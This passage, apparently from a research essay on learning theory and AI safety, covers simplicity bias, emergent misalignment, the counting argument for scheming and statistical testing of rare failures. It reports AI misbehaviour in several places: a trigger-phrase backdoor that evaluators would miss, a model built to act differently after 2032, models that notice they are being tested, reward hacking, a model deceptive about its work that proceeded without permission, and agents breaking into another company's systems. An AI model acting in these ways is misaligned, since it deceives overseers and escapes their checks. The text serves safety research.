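| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

In most of the other cases too, the gap in percentage points shrinks as the data grow. The paper concludes that the update rule matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would explain why a study with larger training sets supported the volume hypothesis. The error rates support the conclusion less clearly. On MNIST, a typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the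 advantage of gradient descent grew.

The architecture still contributes a lot, since a random fit to 600 digits classifies 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. How much it contributes depends on the network's width and depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, a relative of the deep linear network, random fits generalise worse as width grows and better as depth grows.

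### Measuring simplicity

The sampling experiments compare test accuracy and do not measure simplicity. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that random fits generalise because networks with random weights already compute simple functions. On this view, the result depends mainly on how weights encode functions and little on the loss. The paper replicated the result of Chiang et al. with a different loss, but did not replicate it with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

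In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in its final form in 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues studied networks that take seven bits and answer yes or no. Each function is a string of 128 answers, one for each possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They measured a function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which counts the new patterns found when reading through its string. A string that repeats one pattern scores low, and a random-looking one scores high.

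In the experiments, the probability that random weights produced a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, which offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions. If all functions were equally likely, we would expect no network to generalise. For example, if the training data give 64 of the 128 answers, 2⁶⁴ functions fit, and only about one in 220 billion of them gets at most six of the other answers wrong. Larger initial weights weakened the bias towards simple functions by putting networks into a chaotic regime, in which small changes to the input alter the output unpredictably, and these networks generalised worse. Combining the measured bias with the training data gave accurate predictions of what networks learned under stochastic gradient descent.

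This is the most direct evidence for a preference for simplicity, because the researchers measured the preference separately from training and then changed it. But their measure of simplicity works only when one can write out the whole function. It also depends on the order of the inputs, which is an instance of the objection that Sterkenburg and his co-authors raised. Nobody can yet apply it to a language model to tell whether honesty, for example, is simpler than flattery.

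### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour in areas that the training examples never touch. Jan Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, in which the assistant always supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Fine-tuning the newer GPT-4.1 produced a rate of about 50%. On a broader set of questions, chosen in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

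The controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code does not by itself cause misalignment. Models trained on the same flawed code also stayed aligned when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class, so the flaws alone do not cause it either. The misalignment came from examples in which the assistant harmed a user who had not asked for flawed code. Another group of models, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied far more often than the insecure-code models but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so the effect is not just a loss of refusals. In a further experiment, the assistant wrote flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model was misaligned about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would have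 passed it.

The data are compatible with a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be harmful". Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-authors investigated why models learn the broad one. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they produced broad misalignment with bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), they forced a model to learn a narrow rule by penalising any change in its answers outside the training topic. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

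For a weight change of the same size, the broad solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one. It also lost less performance under weight perturbations and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. The first result resembles the behaviour of the two-weight model, where gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. If pretraining has already built a feature for harmful intent, strengthening it takes a small weight change, whereas restricting the harm to one topic requires learning an extra condition.

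This is a good explanation of why the network learns the broad rule, but it was proposed only after the result was known. Experts surveyed before the original publication did not expect the result, and no one had derived it from a bound, a kernel, a scaling law or a learning coefficient. Researchers would have a predictive law if they could estimate how efficient each solution would be for a new data set before fine-tuning, and use those estimates to forecast which one training will reach.

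The amount of training also matters, and the loss at the end of training does not account for this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) scored over a million responses from models at different checkpoints, learning rates and seeds. In one example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, while stopping at step 8 kept it aligned and preserved its performance on the task. In some other cases, keeping the model aligned would require stopping after 75–87% of the progress on the task. A model can therefore learn the narrow skill before it becomes broadly misaligned, and a full theory would have to predict when each happens as well as the end point.

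### The counting argument for hidden goals

A more serious possibility is that a model behaves well in training as a strategy for pursuing some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the probability of this at roughly 25%, under certain assumptions about how developers train advanced models. One of his arguments is a counting argument, which in its strict form runs as follows.

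1. A model without a hidden agenda needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as wanting to do the tasks it receives.
2. A model with a hidden agenda can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals give it a reason to earn high reward for now.
3. So, among the possible models that earn high reward, more have hidden agendas than do not.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a model with a hidden agenda.

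Carlsmith himself relies on a looser version of the argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up with a hidden agenda, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. As in the seven-bit example, far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, yet trained networks often generalise well. They also rejected the assumption behind the second premise that a model has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything.

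Their comparison shows that the fourth step does not follow from the third. The odds of a hidden agenda depend on two ratios:

odds = (number with hidden agendas / number without) × (average probability of each with / average probability of each without).

Each probability here is the chance that training reaches a given model, so the second ratio is an inductive bias, and counting models does not measure it. Suppose that models with hidden agendas are a million times more numerous, and that each extra bit of complexity halves a model's probability. The odds are then nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of a hidden agenda if it takes 10 extra bits, and more than 1,000 to 1 against if it takes 30.

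The reply therefore removes a reason to expect hidden agendas but gives no reason to rule them out. A defender of the argument can count weight settings instead of functions, which takes into account the architecture's bias towards simple functions. The seven-bit example then no longer refutes the method, but the conclusion requires an estimate of the volume of weight settings that produce each kind of model, which nobody has. Even a correct estimate would not be enough, because gradient descent can reach fits quite unlike the typical one, as it did in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues.

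Carlsmith discusses considerations that bear on the missing ratio. A hidden agenda might be simpler to encode, because there are many possible goals and some are very simple, but a model that has one must also use computation to reason about when to behave. These effects work in opposite directions, and neither has been measured. The second premise raises the separate empirical question of whether behaving well in training would preserve the model's goal.

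UK AISI's list of open problems includes which optimisers and architectures tilt a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. UK AISI also asks how strongly harmful behaviour on new kinds of input depends on the random initialisation. Emergent misalignment is evidence that training can favour a broad, unwanted solution over a narrow one. But its training examples openly rewarded harmful behaviour, so the results do not show how often training on good behaviour produces a hidden agenda.

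### Convergence of representations

The choice between solutions would matter less if large networks all ended up with much the same one. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar claim, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of the world. To compare two models, they took an item, such as a picture with its caption, found its nearest neighbours among the other items in each model's internal features, and counted how many neighbours the models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether this indicates weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by a lot of noise.

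*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures by chance. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two models' full tables of similarities between items. If the models' features are independent noise, with d dimensions and n items, the score is roughly d/(d + n). With 1,000 items, two such networks would score about 0.09 at width 100 and 0.80 at width 4,000. Depth has a similar effect when the reported score is the best match among all pairs of layers, because a deeper network has more pairs.

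Gröger's group corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model, so that they no longer corresponded to those in the other, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correction is fair because a score that rises for noise cannot show convergence by itself. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared for measures that compare whole tables. The convergence that remains is real but weaker. Models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

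That agreement is too coarse to determine how a model will behave, since two models can both place flattery near politeness and still differ in when they flatter. Models can also converge on an unintended solution. Soligo, Turner and their co-authors found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets arrived at nearly the same internal direction for misalignment.

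## Guarantees from independent testing

No theory can yet predict which solution a network will reach, so developers test the finished network. Independent tests can give a statistical guarantee without any theory of training, because they treat the network as a black box with a fixed but unknown failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some source, and testers draw n inputs independently from that source. The probability that the network passes every test is

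(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

The right side equals 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. A network with a failure rate above 3/n therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. So if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. As with a generalisation bound, the 95% applies to the testing procedure, not to this particular network.

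To support the claim that the bank's assistant discloses another customer's data in at most one conversation in a million, testers need three million conversations without a disclosure. For a claim of one in 100 million, they need about 300 million. A single failure in n conversations raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the judge notices only half of all failures, the limit when none are observed doubles to 6/n.

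The bound computed from training data required about 700 billion conversations for a model with a million-bit description. The rule of three is the same formula with the description length set to zero, which is valid because the model was fixed before the testers drew their inputs.

Even 300 million tests may not be enough for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models receive billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in 100 million, a billion queries would produce about ten failures.

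### Testing against sampled requirements

The rule of three assumes a single definition of failure, but people usually want many things from a system. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposed a framework for this case called Aligned-PAC, which represents what people want as a large population of requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold that the average loss should not exceed.

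The main example is a self-driving car. One requirement might limit the collision rate in hazardous situations, and another might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads. If training minimised one overall average, small improvements on ordinary roads could outweigh a worse response to rare hazards. Thresholds prevent this because improving on a requirement the model already meets does not offset a failure to meet another.

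Developers train on a sample of requirements and want the model to satisfy the ones they did not sample. If the model's average loss on a requirement is r and the threshold is τ, its violation score is (r − τ)² when r exceeds τ and zero otherwise. The misalignment gap is

G = average score over the whole population − average score over the training requirements.

A large gap means the model performs worse in general than in training. But a small gap is reassuring only if the training error is also small, since a model that fails equally everywhere has a gap of zero.

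To estimate G, testers draw N fresh requirements, test the model on k examples of each and average the scores. They do the same for N random draws from the training requirements, using new examples, and subtract. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. Testing the training requirements doubles the number of examples to 70,120. The formula does not depend on the network's size or how it was trained.

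The permitted error of 0.1 has two sources. An average over 3,506 random requirements may differ from the true average by 0.025. Using only ten examples per requirement can add another 0.025, because chance variation inflates the scores. For example, a model whose true loss exactly equals a threshold of 0.5 has a true score of zero. In small samples, its measured loss is sometimes above the threshold, which raises its score, but a measured loss below the threshold doesn't lower the score to compensate. Each of the two averages can therefore be off by 0.05, so their errors can total 0.1.

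An accuracy of ε = 0.1 is coarse because the scores are squared errors. A model that missed every requirement by 0.32 would score only about 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

### A better estimator and a pass-or-fail certificate

The simple method tests every requirement with the same number of examples. The paper's improved estimator starts with rough scores from one example per requirement, then adds corrections for the change from one example to two, from two to four, and so on. To calculate a correction, testers split a requirement's examples in half and subtract the average of the two halves' scores from the score of the full sample. The corrections shrink quickly as the samples grow, so those that use many examples per requirement can be estimated from few requirements. The total number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³,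 and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the improved estimator needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015, and even then it uses about 300 times as many fresh requirements. At ε = 0.1, it needs about 4.05 million examples and 1.05 million fresh requirements, far more than the simple method. A more careful proof might reduce these numbers.

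A safety claim is closer to a pass-or-fail verdict, and the paper gives a separate certificate for such verdicts. Testers accept the model only if it passes on every sampled requirement. To be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1, they need 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. If testing always revealed a miss of that size, the rule of three would limit the share of such misses to 3/n after n requirements passed. Since 35 examples reveal one at least half the time, the limit doubles to 6/n.

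The certificate needs far more examples when the harm is rare. If the margin is one in a million instead of 0.1, the theorem's formula gives about 350 billion examples per requirement. Setting the threshold to zero, so that a single failure rejects the model, reduces this number. About 700,000 examples then give an even chance of catching a failure rate of one in a million, and 600 such requirements take about 420 million examples.

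### Training to meet the requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method called proxy-boosting ("proxy" is their word for a requirement). It first gives every training requirement equal weight, then repeats three steps.

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
2. Test that model on fresh examples of each requirement.
3. Increase the weights of the requirements on which it did badly, relative to the others.

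The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each task. With high probability, its average loss is below the threshold on every training requirement. This assumes that some single model can meet all the requirements by a margin, and that each round of training comes close enough to the lowest possible weighted loss.

Let ρ be the spare room minus the training shortfall. With 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 24,355 rounds, each with its own training run, which is impractical for large models unless each run is very short. The guarantee applies to the average over the models, so some may violate a requirement.

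The method does not ensure success on new requirements, and the paper leaves open how many training requirements a learner needs to succeed on them. This is the generalisation problem with requirements in place of examples. The testing guarantees avoid this problem because they come from measuring performance on new requirements rather than predicting it.

### What the tests have to resemble

All these guarantees depend on the population from which testers draw their test cases. If that population leaves out something people care about, a model can pass the tests and still behave badly. For example, tests drawn only from programming requirements would not have revealed emergent misalignment.

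The requirements must also be drawn independently. If 3,506 requirements consist of 100 families of near-copies, they provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the possible sampling error rises from 0.025 to about 0.15. Few organisations have thousands of independent requirements, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write them, but warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model under test.

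The model must be fixed before the tests. Suppose a developer runs n tests on each of 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 3/n, and releases one that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. The developer can allow for this by dividing the 5% chance of error among the versions, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 6/n. The guarantee does not cover a model that is trained further after the tests.

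Finally, the model must behave in use as it did under test. Some inputs may be more common in use than in testing, but if we know that none is more than c times as common, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. If c is 100 and testing shows a failure rate of at most one in a million, the rate in use is at most one in 10,000. But there is no such limit for inputs that never occur in testing, or for adversarial inputs that someone has searched for.

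Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Any number of tests with earlier dates would find nothing wrong. Researchers have reported that recent language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so we can't safely assume that they behave the same way in use as in tests.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

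Tests that record only whether a model failed discard information about how likely each query is to cause a failure. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one in 0.1% of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and they use the largest observed values to forecast larger ones.

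Let Q(n) be the value such that only one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, suggests that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. The researchers fit this power law to the ten riskiest queries in a test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. For example, if Q(10) is one in a million and Q(100) is one in a thousand, −ln Q(n) halves with each tenfold increase in n. Q(1,000) is then about 3% and Q(10,000) about 18%.

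The tests used Claude models and automatically generated requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100 to 1,000 queries in each test set. The table gives average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors, for the method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error, simpler method |
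|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

Most of these tests used the probability of a particular text or keyword, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate of the highest elicitation probability was off by a factor of only about 1.5.

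The method gives useful warnings but not a guarantee. Its forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper limit may be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a single query with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 0.01% in the original model and 10% in the altered one. About 50 of 500 samples are then harmful, and if each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 0.01%.

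This technique, importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per query. At a probability of 0.01%, these contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison is a weak check on the rarest cases. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk when the model is in use.

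### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which can be infeasible. For example, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for similar ways to estimate probabilities in small transformers without finding examples.

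"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares methods for estimating how often a language model's top prediction on random inputs is a given token. The tokens tested had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while the true probabilities came from about 4.3 billion runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final internal activations on 65,000 inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

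The table converts the paper's mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale into typical factors.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, input tokens changed independently | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

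The best method for the four-layer model was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for a constant guess. The decomposition still did worse than importance sampling when given more samples, so its assumption of independence contributes to its error. The experiments covered only single-token outputs and only inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. A harmful plan or conversation is much harder to define, and its probability is much harder to estimate.

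These errors also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the estimates were scored after a calibration that uses the true probabilities, which would not be available. Without this calibration, importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition tends to overestimate.

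Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If half of the sampled activations come closer to producing the token at each of 30 steps, the final probability is about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method had lower error than the decomposition in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same error in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful for safety, but nobody has proved that either method gives an upper limit on the true probability. The new method samples from an approximate distribution of activations, and it severely underestimated some probabilities where that distribution was wrong in the tails.

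ARC has since turned to the simpler problem of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does (*Competing with sampling*). *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) addresses this problem for networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method passes statistics of the activations from layer to layer instead of running examples through the network. The paper's theorem concerns the average error over random weights as width goes to infinity, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular trained network.

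ARC hopes to extend the estimates to trained networks by detecting structure as training adds it and using that structure to improve them. This would require some understanding of training, which independent tests do not need. Critics doubt that such low probabilities can be estimated accurately for powerful models.

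## What is missing between laws of training and safety claims

Independent tests need a finished model, but a law of training could in principle let a developer argue before an expensive run that the resulting model will be safe. That argument has several premises, and existing results support only the first well.

### The argument a developer would need

Suppose a company is about to train a new assistant for the bank and wants to claim in advance that the assistant will disclose one customer's data to another in at most one conversation in a million. An argument from a law of training would run as follows.

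1. The law predicts a measurable quantity, such as test loss, for this run.
2. That quantity determines how often the assistant discloses data.
3. The prediction is precise enough for behaviour as rare as one conversation in a million.
4. The link between the quantity and the behaviour holds for the bank's real customers, including any who try to trick the assistant.
5. The link survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
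6. The link holds for this model, although the evidence for it comes from smaller or earlier ones.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. To keep that upper limit below 5%, the developer would need to be more than 99% sure of each premise on average.

### From a predicted loss to a behaviour

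The first premise is fairly well supported for pretraining, since scaling laws can forecast the loss of a large run from small ones. OpenAI now wants to use this loss for safety. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token, as a measure that developers could share when they set safety standards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the published figures come from a fixed, held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The table combines these figures with the abilities that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists.

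| Log-perplexity | Ability that OpenAI noticed at about this level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet known |

Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear in the last range and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The table therefore records only past models, and nobody has a formula for predicting its next row.

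Scores are also difficult to compare between companies because, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If one tokenizer averages four bytes per token and another five, a loss of 1 nat per token equals 0.36 bits per byte for the first and 0.29 for the second. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer.

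None of this makes the proposal a bad one, because OpenAI wants to use the loss to trigger extra precautions, and for that it only has to track capability roughly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using the loss alongside other evaluations to define thresholds, and making progress past the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor the models.

The second premise is much stronger, and the evidence is against it. Yang and Park's city models had similar pretraining losses but generalised very differently after the same fine-tuning.

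### One token in a million

Suppose two models make identical predictions except at one token in a million. There, the first model is almost certain of the correct token, while the second gives it a probability of about two in a billion, which is a loss of 20 nats. The difference in their average losses is

20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002 nats.

By comparison, the standard scaling formula's typical error on the Chinchilla data is about 0.022 nats, which is 1,100 times as large, and the error of a real forecast is probably larger. The bad behaviour would have to affect about one token in 900 to change the average loss by 0.022 nats. The figures in the table are rounded to two decimal places, and the rounding alone can hide a change more than 100 times the size of this one.

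The bank's case is even harder. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens and a disclosure takes ten, one disclosure in a million conversations affects one token in 100 million. At 20 nats each, those tokens change the average loss by 0.0000002 nats.

Better forecasts would not be enough, because the loss is hard to measure that precisely. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, it takes 10 billion held-out tokens to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.00002 nats. Comparing two similar models on the same text would take fewer tokens. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.

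An extremely low loss would rule out such errors on text from the same source. In any context, the expected loss is at least the entropy of the next token, so a good prediction in one context cannot cancel the excess over entropy in another. If this excess averages Δ nats, it can reach 20 nats in at most a fraction Δ/20 of contexts. By the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained with about 100 times Chinchilla's compute would still have an average excess of about 0.07 nats, which allows errors of this size in up to one context in 290. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require an average excess of 0.00002 nats and, by the same formula, about 10²⁰ times more compute.

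A useful law for rare behaviour has to predict the rate of that behaviour directly. The extreme-value forecasts by Jones and colleagues come closest, but they start from tests of a finished model.

### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

The most accurate theories of test error describe average error on inputs from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can choose inputs that produce much larger errors in high dimensions. Take a linear model with 10,000 input features, whose weights differ from the correct ones by a vector of length 0.1. On an input of length 1 in a random direction, its error is typically 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001. An attacker who knows both sets of weights can choose a direction that makes the error 0.1, or 100 times as large. This ratio is the square root of the number of features, so average error becomes a weaker guide to worst-case error as the dimension grows.

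UK AISI would like a bound that connects an attacker's power to the severity of the resulting harm, and another on the probability that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) still work when the model checks its own output. It knows of no earlier work on either question.

Inputs can also change without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

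A longer task is more likely to contain an error even if the model's error rate per action stays the same. With an error rate of 0.1% per action, a task of ten actions has a 1% chance of containing an error, and a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance. The error rate may also change, because a long task takes the model into situations that short ones never reach.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers turn a model into an assistant with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar pretraining losses on OpenAI's test set, so most of the improvement between them came from later stages.

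The later stages of training can also make a model worse. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would continue with tasks without asking for permission. The company hopes to build later products from the same base model with more reinforcement learning. If it succeeds, the rejected and acceptable models will have the same pretraining loss, so no one could have used that loss to tell them apart.

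Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse than pretraining because the model's own behaviour determines the data it learns from. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the scoring program in one attempt in a million, and each round of training multiplies the odds of this by 1.1. After 72 rounds, the model exploits the flaw in only about one attempt in 1,000, but after 145 rounds it does so in half of its attempts. To predict this, a developer would need to know the starting rate and the advantage that the flaw gives, but tests of the starting model could easily miss behaviour this rare.

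UK AISI asks whether theories of ordinary training can be extended to the feedback between a model and its data. Zhu and colleagues proved a bound that covers reinforcement learning, but it certifies accuracy as measured by the scoring program, so an answer that exploits a flaw in that program counts as correct.

### The next model

Scaling laws and μP show that some quantities carry over from small models to large ones. Nobody has shown this for the rate of a harmful behaviour, but developers already have to make decisions that depend on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The precaution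 was sensible, but small runs are evidence about a large one only if the behaviour changes with scale in a known way.

A good record with earlier models is weak evidence too. Suppose ten earlier models were all safe and the next one is a random draw from the same population. The developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of models in that population are unsafe. A more capable model is not a random draw from that population, so its chance of being unsafe may be higher still. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems".

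### What the UK AI Security Institute asks for

UK AISI's learning-theory agenda addresses most of these gaps. It starts by looking for a few coarse quantities that might be enough to describe the training of a network with billions of parameters. Candidates include the spectra of the weight matrices, the alignment between gradients and data, and the effective dimension of the internal features. The institute wants equations for such quantities that predict where a run will end up and whether it will recover from a disturbance such as corrupted data. It also wants a map of the qualitatively different outcomes of training, with measurements that take little enough compute to show during a large run which outcome is approaching.

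The agenda then asks for forecasts of harmful tendencies. One proposal is a "deceptive-goal indicator", a statistic that correlates with whether a model is concealing an objective. If researchers had one, they could check whether a scaling law predicts the model size at which it rises sharply. To calibrate it, they would need models known to have hidden objectives, but models deliberately trained to have them may differ from those that develop them unprompted. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this indicator.

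Third, UK AISI asks whether learning theory can be used to detect that a model has reached at least a local optimum. This matters for debate, a proposed method for supervising capable systems in which AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Some proofs about such methods guarantee good behaviour at an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, but the guarantee is of little use if training stops somewhere else.

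Two examples show why this is difficult. Suppose one player chooses x to lower the product xy and another chooses y to raise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but if both follow their gradients simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from it by √1.01, so they slowly spiral outwards. The second example shows that a flat loss curve isn't reliable evidence of convergence. The networks Barbier and colleagues trained could stay on a plateau even though the data allowed a much better solution.

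Even at an equilibrium, some of these proofs guarantee honest answers only in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. UK AISI asks how to keep the error rate at ε once the system is in use, and how to restrict what the system can do in the remaining cases. Continued training on new inputs reduces distribution shift, but it bounds only the average error, and in some settings a single error could do large-scale harm. One suggestion is to let a model decline tasks that it might get wrong, but then the developers get no training data from the hardest cases.

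### Safety cases for training

Developers have to justify their training runs before anyone answers these questions. In other industries, developers usually justify a system with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally lead to a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

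OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

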